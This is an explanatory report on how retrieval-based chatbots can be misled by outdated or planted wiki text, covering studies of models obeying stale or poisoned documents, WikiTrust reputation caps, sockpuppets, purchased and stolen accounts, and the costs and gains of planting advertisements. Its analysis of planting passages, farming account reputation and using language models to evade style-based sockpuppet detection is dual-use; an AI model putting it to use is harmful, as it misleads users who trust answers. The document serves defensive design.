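The English article on the designer Kate Spade averaged 2,117 views per 48 hours before her death in 2018. In the 48 hours after it, the article had 3,417,416 views, about 1,600 times as many. At that average rate, a 29-minute delay would affect about 34,000 views, compared with about 21 on an ordinary day. A one-day delay would affect about 1.7 million. These figures count article views, not chatbot questions, but people probably ask chatbots about the same events.

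Deaths are also an obvious thing to lie about, and in the first few minutes a false report can have the same wording as a true one. In January 2009, English Wikipedia falsely reported the deaths of two US senators, Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy, and its co-founder Jimmy Wales responded by proposing Flagged Revisions.

Experienced volunteers often update an article within minutes of its subject's death, and the software approves their edits automatically. A reviewed version may therefore be current while a settled version with a one-day wait still describes the person as living. However, a newcomer's pending edit on the same page would delay that update.

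### What outdated text does to an answer

A pinned page is most harmful when a model believes it over newer evidence. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HoH*. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and wrote questions about those facts. They gave each model a passage with the current answer and three irrelevant passages. They also tried replacing one irrelevant passage with the outdated version. They dated every passage and told the models to prefer the newest information.

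| Model | Correct, without outdated text | Correct, with it | Wrong, without outdated text | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% | 80.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 68.5% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the models didn't commit to an answer. The same thing could happen if a system retrieved a pinned article alongside a news report with the latest facts.

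Ouyang and colleagues also made their search engine rank older pages lower. The share of questions with an outdated page in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a page giving the current answer also fell, from 87% to 70%.

These are fairly old and small models, but stronger ones have the same weakness. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official advice, law or software had changed. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without any documents. After reading one outdated document, it got 74 of those 83 wrong.

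Developers often tell a model to follow the retrieved document so that it doesn't invent things, but this instruction makes its answers worse when the document is outdated. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied an outdated medical document without the instruction, 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's became wrong. With the instruction, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

Labelling a page with a date, such as "version of 2 November", helps only a little. In a further test, Ahmed and colleagues paired the same old document with two question dates, one when its advice still applied and one later. The models barely changed their answers. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. A wiki's history can show when somebody replaced a particular sentence, which is more useful than the page's date, but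 the system still has to decide whether the replacement is genuine.

In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on exam questions. It answered 42.3% correctly with no documents, 98.6% with accurate documents and 27% with documents containing fluent errors. Yang and colleagues treat these artificial errors as a stand-in for outdated or mistyped facts, but the errors resemble planted text at least as closely, so the result is a reason to worry about both.

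Retrieval can also make answers worse when the text has no obvious error. In *TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark of questions that involve time, a Llama model scored 77.3 out of 100 with no documents, lower with every search method tested, and 80.5 with exactly the right documents. *TEMPO* suggests that documents covering only part of the relevant period misled the model, but it didn't test that explanation separately.

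### Comparing the two kinds of harm

Suppose that each answer containing planted text does 10 points of harm and each answer that misses an update does 1 point. Then:

harm = 10 × (answers with planted text) + (answers that miss an update)

The bridge article is an example of a stable topic. In an ordinary year it gets four planted edits, one real change and 10 questions a day. The planted edits last as long as those in the earlier invented set, where 70% disappear after five minutes and 1% are still there after a year.

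The bridge closing is an example of a breaking topic. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions an hour about it for the first day and 100 a day after that. There is an even chance that somebody plants text early on the first day. Because so many people are watching, 90% of such edits last five minutes and the other 10% last six hours.

To keep the sums simple, every question in both cases depends on the text that changed. Each cell gives the harm from planted text, plus the harm from missed updates:

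| Waiting time | Stable topic | Breaking topic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,501 + 0 = 2,501 | 3,375 + 0 = 3,375 |
| 10 minutes | 2,499 + 0 = 2,499 | 2,917 + 167 = 3,083 |
| 1 hour | 2,495 + 0 = 2,495 | 2,500 + 1,000 = 3,500 |
| 1 day | 2,440 + 10 = 2,450 | 0 + 24,000 = 24,000 |
| 1 week | 2,280 + 70 = 2,350 | 0 + 24,600 = 24,600 |
| 30 days | 1,820 + 300 = 2,120 | 0 + 26,900 = 26,900 |

On the breaking topic, ten minutes is the best of these waits. Waiting an hour is slightly worse than not waiting, and waiting a day is about seven times as harmful. On the stable topic, longer waits keep helping, but waiting a week removes only 6% of the harm because the few long-lived planted edits again cause most of it.

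A one-day wait delays every real update by 24 hours, but it shortens the use of a planted edit by at most that long, and usually by much less, since most planted edits would have been removed sooner anyway. With the removal times for the stable topic, the wait shortens that use by about 3.7 hours per planted edit. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if planted edits outweigh real updates by more than about 6.6 to 1, counting both their number and the harm each does. In the stable example the ratio is 40 to 1, because there are four planted edits for each real update and each does ten times the harm.

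The factor of 10 is a guess, and it should depend on the subject. It is a nuisance to miss a change in a restaurant's opening hours, but missing the withdrawal of a drug could be as dangerous as believing an advertisement.

### Corrections have to wait too

A waiting period delays corrections along with other new text. If an article has given the wrong dose of a drug for three years and a pharmacist without an account fixes it, the system will keep repeating the wrong dose until the fix has settled or a reviewer has approved it. Delayed corrections should therefore count as missed updates, even when the facts themselves have not changed.

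The delay can also keep planted text in use for longer. If the system waits one day before using new text, it normally uses an advertisement that lasts three days on a wiki for two days, because a revert restores text the system has already accepted. If Devi rewrites the paragraph instead, her text is new and has to wait a day, so the system uses the advertisement for three days.

One way to reduce this is to accept corrections from trusted editors immediately, as Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia's dumps. Another is to stop using a sentence as soon as anyone deletes it, and bring it back if the deletion doesn't last. The second method would stop the system from repeating the wrong dose, but it would also let a new account suppress an accurate safety warning for a while, so it is probably better suited to claims that are harmless to leave out.

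### Mixed policies

A system can use different delays for different questions. It can use the settled version to answer who designed a bridge and a much newer version to answer whether the bridge is open today. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) describes software that similarly chooses which period to search based on whether a question is about now or a particular year. Its tests used a small program that copies answers out of passages, so they don't show how well a chatbot would do with the same method.

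The delay can also depend on the edit. Finnish Wikipedia has a bot that uses rules to approve some waiting edits, because Flagged Revisions tends to build up a huge backlog. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Rewriting PendingChangesBot from PHP to Python* lists rules for a new version meant to work on several editions. The bot would approve edits by certain trusted users and edits that restore already reviewed text. It would leave an edit for a human reviewer if the revert-risk score is high, if the edit adds a link to a new website, or if an administrator has since blocked the editor.

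A retrieval system could apply similar rules on wikis with no reviewers, but the rules need care. One proposed rule approves edits that change only references, so it would let through a false citation.

A third possibility is to give the model the pinned text together with whatever has changed since, but models don't always handle two versions well. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, asked a small model 130 questions about the current state of some software. It answered 95.4% correctly when it saw only the current value, and 84.6% when the text also gave the old one, in the form "was A; is now B". That was an easy case because the text stated which value was current, which the system can't state for an unconfirmed edit.

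Yadav also found that when an old statement reappeared after being replaced, the memory software treated it as a new change, and accuracy fell from 98.5% to 10.8%. A late copy from a slow crawler could have the same effect on systems that keep their own copies of pages. Software can't distinguish an old copy from a genuine revert by the text alone, but it can by the revision number. If the system already has revision 103, a copy of revision 102 is old, but the same text arriving as revision 104 means somebody has restored it.

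Showing the model the latest changes also undoes much of the protection that pinning provides, since the changes may include planted text. A label such as "unconfirmed" might make the model more cautious about a false claim, but it wouldn't reliably stop the model from following a planted instruction. It is safer to have ordinary software compare the two versions and report only which part of the page changed and when. For the bridge, the software would report that somebody edited the section on access 20 minutes ago, without showing the model the new sentence. The model could then look for a second source, such as the highway authority's website, or warn the user that its information may be out of date.

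## Can sockpuppets and purchased accounts acquire these signals?

Someone who wants to plant text can acquire most of the signals described so far. They can run several accounts that support one another, do honest work until other editors trust them, or buy or steal an account that already has a good record. A 2008 design limits how far cooperating accounts can raise one another's reputation, but it can't stop someone from earning a good reputation and then misusing it. Getting a trusted account takes enough time or money to discourage small advertisers, but on a popular subject, one planted passage could be worth many times that investment.

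### One person with many accounts

Wikipedia relies on people checking each other's work, which fails when one person poses as several by using multiple accounts. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that a network can't realistically prevent it unless a central authority certifies identities. That authority would have to check people's identities, as in Friedman and Resnick's remedy for easily created pseudonyms. It would also have to find and cancel lost or stolen identities, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*.

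Wikipedia has no such authority. It expects each person to use one account but doesn't enforce this by technical means, as *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (2013) explains. A sockpuppet is an extra account that somebody secretly runs alongside another. Some people have good reasons for a second account, such as editors who need to protect themselves when they work on politically contentious articles (Raszewski and De Kock, *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, 2025).

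Each sockpuppet has to build up its own edit count, but accounts can help each other gain reputation when it is based on whether text survives, because every edit counts as a vote on earlier ones. Under the 2007 rules, one account could damage a page so that another gained reputation for repairing it. A group could also keep building on each other's text so that it seemed to survive. The owner could abandon any account that lost reputation in the process.

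Adler and colleagues thought such schemes could have crippled WikiTrust, so they fixed the weaknesses before releasing it. They recall that neither the users nor the researchers who gave them feedback showed any interest in this work.

### A cap on what accounts can do for each other

The fix comes from Chatterjee and colleagues. As in the 2007 system, the software compares each edit with an earlier version of the page and a later one. Under the new rule, the edit can't raise its author's reputation above that of whoever wrote either version:

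new reputation = max[R, min(E, L, R + gain)]

R is the author's current reputation, and E and L are the reputations of the people who wrote the earlier and later versions. The gain is what the author would have earned without the cap, which does not apply to losses.

Suppose Visitor88 has a reputation of 20 and makes an edit that would earn 300 points without the cap:

| Author of earlier version | Author of later version | Visitor88's new reputation |
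|---|---|---|
| Marta (5,000) | Devi (5,000) | 320 |
| Marta (5,000) | Another editor (200) | 200 |
| Marta (5,000) | Visitor88's sockpuppet (15) | 20 |

The sockpuppet's approval is worth nothing because its reputation is lower than Visitor88's.

Chatterjee and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every account in a group has a reputation below some level r, and the group does no useful work, none of its accounts can rise above r. An edit counts as useful if it left the page closer to a later version than an earlier version was, and both versions came from accounts with reputations of at least r.

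The proof covers any comparison that might raise the reputation of an account in the group. If the author of either of the other two versions has a reputation of r or less, the cap keeps the account from rising above r. If both authors have reputations above r, the account gains no reputation, because a useless edit by definition doesn't bring the page closer to what such editors wrote later.

The theorem limits the group's highest reputation, but not how many accounts can reach it. Someone who buys one account with a high reputation may therefore be able to raise other accounts to the same level.

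The theorem also depends on what counts as useful. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that useful edits nearly always take effort, since random additions or deletions are unlikely to match what good editors write later. But correcting a common spelling mistake is useful and takes almost no effort. By the paper's formula, restoring a page to its last good version can also count as useful, even if the same person damaged it from another account. Software based on this design should probably give little credit for exact restorations, although this would also reduce honest editors' credit for repairing vandalism.

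### Letting anyone rise at all

Everyone on a new wiki starts with almost no reputation, so the cap would prevent anyone from gaining more. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore lift the cap from an edit once it has gone a set time without a negative score from any later version. The theorem still holds if somebody with a reputation of at least r edits or checks every page at least once in that time.

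That condition is demanding. The test used a one-day wait, but according to Carlini and colleagues' figures, about a tenth of reverts on English Wikipedia take longer. WikiTrust waited a few days. Adler and colleagues say the protection works where a site has no "dark corner" hidden from its other users. An article that nobody checks for a month has much the same effect as a hidden one.

The capped rules also sometimes let authors earn more credit by splitting one edit into several, because the software might credit them repeatedly for the same improvement. One solution is to compare each edit only with the version immediately before it. An author who brings the page 100 words closer to its later form then gets credit for 100 words, whether they do it in one edit or in three that move it 60 words closer, 20 further away and 60 closer again.

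But that solution alone would let accounts with low reputations deny other people credit by editing just before them, since the cap would then depend on the low reputation. The final version of the algorithm also looks further back in the page's history and bases the gain on the less favourable comparison.

Chatterjee and colleagues repeated the 2007 test of how well low reputation predicts short-lived edits, using 100,000 articles from French Wikipedia with about 56 million revisions up to March 2008. Precision was 31.7% with the 2007 rules and 31.5% with the final algorithm, and recall was 93.1% with both, so the protection barely reduced accuracy. Like the earlier tests, this one used ordinary edit histories, so it didn't measure how well the algorithm withstands attacks.

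### Good work followed by one bad edit

No version of the theorem covers someone who does useful work for a year and then inserts an advertisement. Their reputation is genuine, and it makes the bad edit look safer.

An account with a high reputation may keep most of it after adding an advertisement. Under the 2007 rules, if the next three editors each have a reputation of 100 and leave out a ten-word advertisement, its author loses about 5,500 points. An account with 20,000 points would still have about 14,500, far above the threshold for low reputation.

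The best-known example is from XZ Utils, an open-source file-compression tool included in many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to it for about two years, became one of its maintainers and then, in early 2024, released versions containing a back door. An engineer discovered it about five weeks after the first of those releases, while investigating why logins had become slow. Anyone who checked the account's history before those releases would have seen a productive contributor.

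Other accounts try to look experienced with much less work. Pursell (2024) warned in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* that accounts were commenting on and approving GitHub issues and pull requests that were already closed, apparently to improve their activity records. This could fool a system that counts contributions, but not one that measures the survival of code, because these accounts hadn't changed any.

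An account keeps its reputation when it is sold to a new person, just as it does when its owner's intentions change. Under Wikipedia's policy on multiple accounts, administrator status reflects trust in an individual, not an account, but software that reads public edit histories can only score the account. It could look for signs of a new owner, such as a long silence followed by edits on unfamiliar subjects, but honest editors also take breaks and develop new interests.

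### Sockpuppets in positions of trust

People can make the same mistake as the software. In October 2021, an account called Eostrix applied to become an administrator of English Wikipedia. The account was two years old and had 22,000 edits, and its supporters outnumbered its opponents 123 to 1, according to Wikipedia's *Requests for adminship/Eostrix* (2021). During the vote, the Arbitration Committee, elected editors who handle the most serious disputes, blocked Eostrix as a sockpuppet of the banned editor Icewhiz.

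*The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded* (Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues, 2021) reports that the committee's decision wasn't unanimous and that the committee published little evidence. Somebody claiming to be Eostrix denied the accusation on a discussion site, where others pointed out that both accounts wrote "all be it" instead of "albeit". An editor familiar with the case credited one committee member, who had long pursued the suspicion. Some editors argued that the IP address and browser records available to investigators would not have exposed this account.

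Readers disagreed about how much work the edits had taken. One allowed two minutes per edit and estimated more than 700 hours. Another found that only about 8,500 of the edits were to articles and that 84% of those were automated, which left about 48 hours of ordinary article writing. Some joked that Wikipedia had got thousands of useful edits out of an enemy. The second reader replied that the investigation and its aftermath had wasted far more of the community's time.

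The Signpost's *Admin desysopped* (2007) reports on an earlier sockpuppeteer, Runcorn, who was an administrator and whose sockpuppets voted together in deletion debates and elections. In one election for administrator, a candidate narrowly failed with 69% support. Without the six opposing votes from Runcorn and the sockpuppets, support would have been 75%, possibly enough to succeed. According to the article, this was at least the sixth sockpuppeting case involving an administrator.

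A year later, investigators found that the same person also ran a trusted account on Wikiquote, Wikipedia's sister site for quotations. That account had checkuser rights, which gave it access to the IP records that editors use to catch sockpuppets. According to The Signpost's *Wikiquote checkuser found to be sockpuppeteer* (2008), the editor who led the investigation stressed that the account had not misused those rights.

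Administrators have also been accused of editing for personal or commercial gain. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2015) describes Wifione, an English Wikipedia administrator accused of using sockpuppets and administrator's tools to edit with a major conflict of interest. When it was published, Wifione had already resigned as an administrator, and ten arbitrators had voted to ban Wifione for at least a year.

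These cases involve a small share of all administrators, but they include only the people who were caught. They also show that requested rights are evidence of what other editors believed about an account, which a determined person can influence.

### Paid editing through other people's accounts

A client who hires someone else to edit doesn't need to acquire an account. The Jerusalem Post reported on an investigation in which the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, accused a London public relations firm of arranging paid Wikipedia edits on behalf of Qatar. Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026) quotes the lab's researcher Alberto Fittarelli, who told the Bureau that small edits make a story credible because people hardly notice them.

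The Elephant's *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (2026) reports that editors reverted one of the altered pages, about the African farming organisation AGRA, after the Bureau published its findings. Until then, any system that trusts text because it survives would have treated the edits as accepted. Removing a true criticism can also be harder to classify than inventing a ferry company, because it adds no false sentence for a reader or fact-checker to find.

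### Stolen accounts

An attacker can also steal an account. In March 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation locked 35,893 accounts after someone tried large numbers of leaked usernames and passwords on its sites. Bri, Kolbe and colleagues (2025) report in *35,000 user accounts compromised, locked in attempted credential-stuffing attack* that apparently none of the accounts used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

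In a different incident in March 2026, accounts acted without their owners' knowledge. According to AusCERT (2026), an Australian computer security organisation, a malicious script copied itself into users' personal settings and into a file that Wikimedia's software loads for every visitor. It then used each infected account's permissions to try to alter other scripts. Engineers removed the script, but it was still unclear whether somebody had released it by accident, on purpose or through a compromised account.

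A retrieval system should treat a stolen account differently from a deceptive one. If someone stole Marta's password yesterday, her sentence from 2016 is as good as before, and only the recent edits need checking. If Marta's account turned out to be a long-term sockpuppet, all its edits would need checking. The system therefore has to read the reason given for a block or lock, which may be vague, as with blocks for "disruption".

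### What accounts cost to buy

An aged account is one registered long ago, often with some history, that its owner can sell. The available research on prices mostly concerns social media. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, collected 38,253 advertisements from 11 marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking prices were:

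| Platform | Median asking price |
|---|---|
| Facebook | $14 |
| X | $17 |
| Instagram | $298 |
| TikTok | $755 |
| YouTube | $759 |

Beluri and colleagues found that about 30% of the advertised accounts with visible creation dates were created before 2020, so a rule that trusts accounts over four years old would have accepted many of them. When the team checked 11,457 of the advertised accounts, 19.7% were no longer active. The team counts all the inactive accounts as blocked by the platforms, although some owners may have deleted or renamed theirs.

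Asking prices can be much higher than what buyers pay. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) examined 25,404 advertisements on one marketplace, whose asking prices averaged about $14,400. The amount was disclosed for only 1,590 transactions there, and those averaged about $730. A few sellers asking more than $1 million pull up the average asking price, and the disclosed sales are probably a fraction of the total.

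New accounts are much cheaper. Many platforms text a code to check that each new account has a real phone number, and some companies sell access to numbers that can receive these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices of $0.26 per code for US numbers, $0.10 for British ones and $4.93 for Japanese ones, in the year to July 2025. The researchers' attempts to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

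None of these prices applies directly to Wikipedia. It doesn't ask new users for a phone number, so registering is free. Its accounts also have no followers, which are probably much of what buyers of Instagram or YouTube accounts pay for. A trusted Wikipedia account mostly requires somebody to spend time editing.

### How well software detects sockpuppets

On Wikipedia, people mostly find sockpuppets by hand. An editor presents evidence to an administrator, who may ask for a check of IP addresses. A retrieval system has only public clues, such as writing style.

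Raszewski and De Kock tested how well writing style can reveal sockpuppets, using the comments that editors write to describe each edit, drawn from 23,610 past investigations. They trained their software on thousands of investigations so that it could learn one person's habits from a few examples, whereas earlier software learned how sockpuppets write in general. For each new case, they trained it on the person's most active account and had it distinguish edits by that person's other accounts from edits by unrelated people.

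In 1,355 test investigations, about 69% of the edits the software flagged came from sockpuppets, and it found about 71% of the sockpuppets' edits. Without the training on earlier investigations, those figures were about 60% and 70%. The software performed poorly on people who wrote very short comments or none, since many honest editors do the same.

Sockpuppets made about a third of the edits in the data, far more than in ordinary use. If they made 50 of every 1,000 edits, software with the same error rates would correctly flag about 35 of those 50 and wrongly flag about 155 edits by other people. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the software can't replace human investigators, but could provide extra evidence or suggest accounts to investigate. As with the vandalism classifiers, the training data contains only sockpuppets that somebody had already caught.

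Looking for accounts that support each other would also miss many cases. *An Army of Me* (2017), a study of online discussion communities, found that one sockpuppet supported the other in 30% of pairs, attacked it in 10%, and mostly stayed neutral in the rest. Comparing profile details helps even less with accounts for sale. Beluri and colleagues could link fewer than 5% of them to one another this way.

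Platforms don't reliably remove fake accounts, even after somebody has identified them. For *Social Media Manipulation 2024*, NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre, bought fake engagement to test how platforms would respond. Most platforms struggled to remove the fake accounts, and X, which had made good progress, removed half of those identified.

### Do language models make a good history cheaper?

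Language models probably make these signals easier to acquire, although none of these studies measured by how much. A language model can find spelling mistakes, tidy sentences and write a different comment for every edit, which can reduce the work needed to reach 500 edits or earn a reputation based on survival. If the edits are good, as they may be, neither the cap on reputation nor a revert-risk classifier is likely to count them against the account.

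Eostrix's record suggests that a high edit count was already easy to acquire in 2021, since most of the account's article edits were automated. Language models help more with the original writing that persuades other editors that an account belongs to a knowledgeable person. They also make sockpuppets harder to detect by writing style. Raszewski and De Kock did not test their software on text that a model had rewritten, and a sockpuppeteer who uses one is unlikely to keep making errors such as "all be it".

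The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used AI to carry on conversations.

Language models can't make an account older, so a new account still needs 30 days to become extended confirmed. Someone can prepare many accounts at once, however, so a waiting period delays an attack more than it limits the attack's size.

### Comparing the cost with the gain

The two minutes per edit suggested for Eostrix give a rough idea of the cost. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour:

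| Record | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A new account | 0 | $0 |
| 500 edits (extended confirmed) | 17 | $330 |
| Eostrix's ordinary article edits | 48 | $950 |
| All 22,000 of Eostrix's edits | 733 | $14,700 |

If a language model did nine-tenths of the work, the 500 edits would cost about $33 plus the price of running the model.

For an advertiser, the gain from a planted passage is:

gain = questions × share of answers that repeat it × share of users who buy × profit per sale

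Suppose that 45% of answers repeat the passage, which is about the middle of the range that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found when an agent retrieved the altered page. Suppose also that 1% of the people who get such an answer buy the product. These results use invented numbers of questions and profits:

| Planted passage | Questions answered while it is up | Profit per sale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
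| Corran ferry, 10 questions a day, up for 30 days | 300 | $20 | $27 |
| Antivirus software, 1,000 questions a day, up for 30 days | 30,000 | $50 | $6,750 |
| The same software, up for 26 minutes | 18 | $50 | $4 |

The ferry company would need about 12 such passages to recover the cost of an account with 500 edits. One passage would earn the software company about 20 times that cost, unless editors removed it quickly. Removing the passage within minutes does far more to make the attack unprofitable than requiring a few hundred edits. A retrieval system that waits a day before using new text would eliminate the gain in the last row.

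An owner can also use one account to plant several passages, which spreads the money or effort spent acquiring it. If editors remove one passage and the rest stay in use, the account is still useful. If the retrieval system drops all of the account's unconfirmed text when editors block the account, the owner loses every passage at once and has to start again. This defence works only if editors recognise that the first passage was planted deliberately and the system checks for new blocks.

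The calculation doesn't apply to a government or company that wants to hide a scandal, since it isn't trying to make a sale and may be willing to spend much more. A higher threshold is of limited use against such a client. Requiring 5,000 edits instead of 500 would raise the labour cost to about $3,300, which is still less than the software company's gain from one passage. It would also exclude many more honest contributors.

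## Which of these signals exist outside Wikipedia?

Wikipedia publishes every revision with its author, but most sites publish only the current text. GitHub and OpenStreetMap have histories about as complete as Wikipedia's. Stack Exchange has most of the same data but sets tighter conditions on commercial AI use. Reddit, which chatbots cite heavily, offers outsiders little more than account data and votes.

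### Five platforms compared

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, including Stack Overflow for programmers. GitHub hosts software projects and their documentation. OpenStreetMap is a world map made by volunteers, while Google Maps lets users suggest corrections but Google controls the map.

| Platform | What is public about a contributor | Old versions | Who checks changes | Access for an outside retrieval system |
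|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Karma, account age, number of contributions, and posts unless hidden | Not public | Moderators, mostly after publication | Free for non-commercial use; commercial use needs Reddit's approval |
| Stack Exchange | Reputation and how it was earned, posts, strongest subjects | Public | Two reviewers for most newcomers' edits; nobody beforehand for most new answers | Public interface, but the company expects commercial AI developers to buy a licence |
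| GitHub | Profile and activity in public projects | Public for public projects | Each project's maintainers | Anyone can copy a public project, subject to its licence |
| OpenStreetMap | Username, account age and all edits | Public | Volunteers, after publication | Full history available under an open licence |
| Google Maps | Reviews and photos, but no list of edits | Not public | Google | Current listings through a paid service, without edit data |

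### Reddit

Reddit karma is a running total based on the votes a user's posts and comments receive. Neowin reports that a profile also summarises the user's account age, total contributions and active communities. Since June 2025, users have been able to hide their posts and comments from their profiles. According to Stuff (2025), moderators can still see all of a user's posts and comments for 28 days after that user posts or comments in their community. A retrieval system doesn't have this access.

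Reddit users can edit their comments, and the site then shows only the new text. A comment could therefore collect votes for months and keep its score after its author added an advertisement. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages, used to be one way to find the earlier wording. Reddit has since decided to block it from posts, comments and profiles because AI companies had been scraping Reddit data from the archive, according to a report in The Verge that Willison quotes. A developer who wants to detect edited comments now has to keep copies of the originals.

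Collecting these signals from Reddit requires permission. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told reporters that anyone who crawls the site needs "some sort of agreement", according to Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024). Researchers can use Reddit's official data interface for free, but even they may not get a contributor's full record. NetLab UFRJ, a Brazilian university laboratory, found in its assessment *Reddit* that the same search returned different numbers of posts depending on how the results were sorted.

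Google has a paid agreement with Reddit. BetaNews' *Google can now train AI with Reddit posts* quotes an announcement that Google would receive "enhanced signals" to help it understand Reddit content. It is unclear whether these signals include information about contributors.

Reddit has also gone to court, accusing Anthropic of scraping posts to train its Claude models. Anthropic tried to have the case heard as a federal copyright dispute. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that a judge sent it back to a California state court in March 2026 because Reddit's claims concern contracts, access and users' privacy. The order doesn't decide who is right, but it matters to developers because fair use is a defence against copyright claims, not against a claim of breaking a site's terms.

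Getting the text from a search engine doesn't avoid the problem. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (August 2026) reported that Reddit could continue a lawsuit accusing two companies of taking its posts from Google's search results.

### Why votes are not edit survival

On the wiki in the earlier example, Devi removed the Corran ferry advertisement with one edit. Suppose the same advertisement is a Reddit comment with a score of 40. Devi can downvote it, which lowers the score to 39, or reply that no such ferry exists. Either way, the comment keeps its original wording, and a retrieval system can still fetch it.

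Only the author can rewrite a comment, so its survival is almost no evidence that other people accept it. The only number left is the vote score, which doesn't measure acceptance either, because people vote for jokes, opinions they share and stories they enjoy. Karma adds these votes together across subjects, so someone popular in a football community can arrive in a medical one with a high total.

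Adler and colleagues call systems based on votes or ratings "user-driven" and systems like WikiTrust "content-driven". They point out that people with strong feelings are more likely to leave a rating, and that buyers and sellers sometimes give each other high ratings to get high ratings in return. A Reddit user who votes for bad text also risks nothing, unlike a wiki editor who restores it.

Votes have an advantage over the silence that WikiTrust counts as approval, because a vote is a deliberate response to a particular comment. Votes are also easier to understand. Adler and colleagues note that people tend to accept a count of positive and negative votes but question a score that an algorithm has calculated.

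Stack Overflow (2026) is testing a stricter kind of feedback on Stack Overflow for Agents, a site where AI coding agents exchange solutions. Contributors earn reputation by trying others' solutions and reporting what worked, instead of by posting. Each agent's record is tied to its owner's Stack Overflow account. These reports should be better evidence than votes because somebody has had to use the answer, but accounts could still file false reports for one another. The site opened as a beta in June 2026, and its announcement gives no results.

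### Stack Exchange has both votes and revisions

On Stack Exchange, users can edit each other's questions and answers, and anyone can read the earlier versions. On most of its sites, a user needs 2,000 reputation points to edit directly. Edits by users with fewer points wait until two reviewers agree to accept or reject them, according to a guide on Meta Stack Exchange. The post's author can accept or reject an edit alone, and can usually overturn the reviewers' decision afterwards.

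Accepted edits earn two points each, up to a total of 1,000, so someone can't reach 2,000 by correcting spelling alone and has to earn the rest mostly from votes on their own posts. The site also hides rejected spam from visitors who aren't logged in, so that spammers have nothing to show their clients.

This review covers edits to existing posts, but a new account that wants to recommend an invented product can usually post a new answer, which appears immediately. Edit survival is also less informative than on Wikipedia, because editors are supposed to respect the author's meaning. A reader who thinks an answer is wrong will normally vote against it, comment or write a competing answer, which leaves the false sentence in the original.

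Stack Exchange still has unusually good data on contributors. Its official API supplies post revisions, suggested edits, the public part of each user's reputation history and the subjects in which a user scores best. Yardım and colleagues found that on Wikipedia, skill in one subject often didn't carry over to another, and these subject listings would help with that problem.

It is less clear whether a commercial retrieval system may use all this. The posts carry a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit. But since July 2024, anyone downloading the full dataset has had to agree not to use it to train a language model, according to heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*. Retrieval isn't training, so this condition alone doesn't seem to forbid it.

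Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) describes blocking and rate limits for unlicensed commercial use, and says the company had blocked commercial applications that used posts without attribution. Stack Overflow sells a commercial licence that includes feedback from users and moderators.

A retrieval system that uses unofficial copies could repeat bogus entries as fact. According to the notes to a volunteer re-release, Stack Exchange (2026), the June 2025 dataset contained such entries, which served as watermarks. The volunteers had found none in the December 2025 data when they uploaded it.

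### WikiTrust applied to code

Git, the software behind GitHub, saves every change to a project with its exact text, time and author. Outsiders usually propose changes, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. The author's name is whatever that person typed into their own computer, so a retrieval system should look at the account that submitted the change or check for a cryptographic signature.

In 2012, West and Lee tested whether WikiTrust could score programmers from this kind of history. They used the code of Wikipedia's MediaWiki software, which its developers then kept in an older system called Subversion. They replayed the history of the files written in PHP, the project's main programming language, as if each file were a wiki page. WikiTrust made about 40,000 changes to the reputations of 183 programmers, and 87% of those changes were increases.

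The reputation scores reflected more than how much each programmer had written. The programmer who had changed the second-largest amount of code ranked 14th by reputation, and another with the maximum reputation ranked 78th by number of file revisions.

West and Lee checked whether the losses were fair by drawing 100 at random from the larger half and reading the next programmer's explanation of each change and any related bug reports. The reason was unclear in 19 cases. They judged 51 of the other 81 losses (63%) justified, because the earlier code had caused errors or needed substantial repair.

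The paper labels the 51 cases "constructive" and the 30 "unconstructive", which would make only 37% of the reputation losses justified. The labels are probably swapped, because the abstract and the accuracy figure both count the 51 as bad contributions. Even the resulting 63% comes from a small sample that two researchers classified by judgement. They also examined only losses, so the test doesn't show how much bad code did not lower its author's reputation.

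About two-thirds of the unfair losses had causes that are common in programming and rarer in an encyclopaedia. When somebody renamed a file, Subversion recorded a deletion and a new file, and everyone who had written the old one lost reputation. Programmers also lost reputation when a colleague replaced their notes about unfinished work with working code, or when their good code was removed because a faster method had become available.

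Programmers sometimes removed a change until there was time to test it. If the change later came back in much the same form, the person who had removed it lost reputation, as if they had reverted good work.

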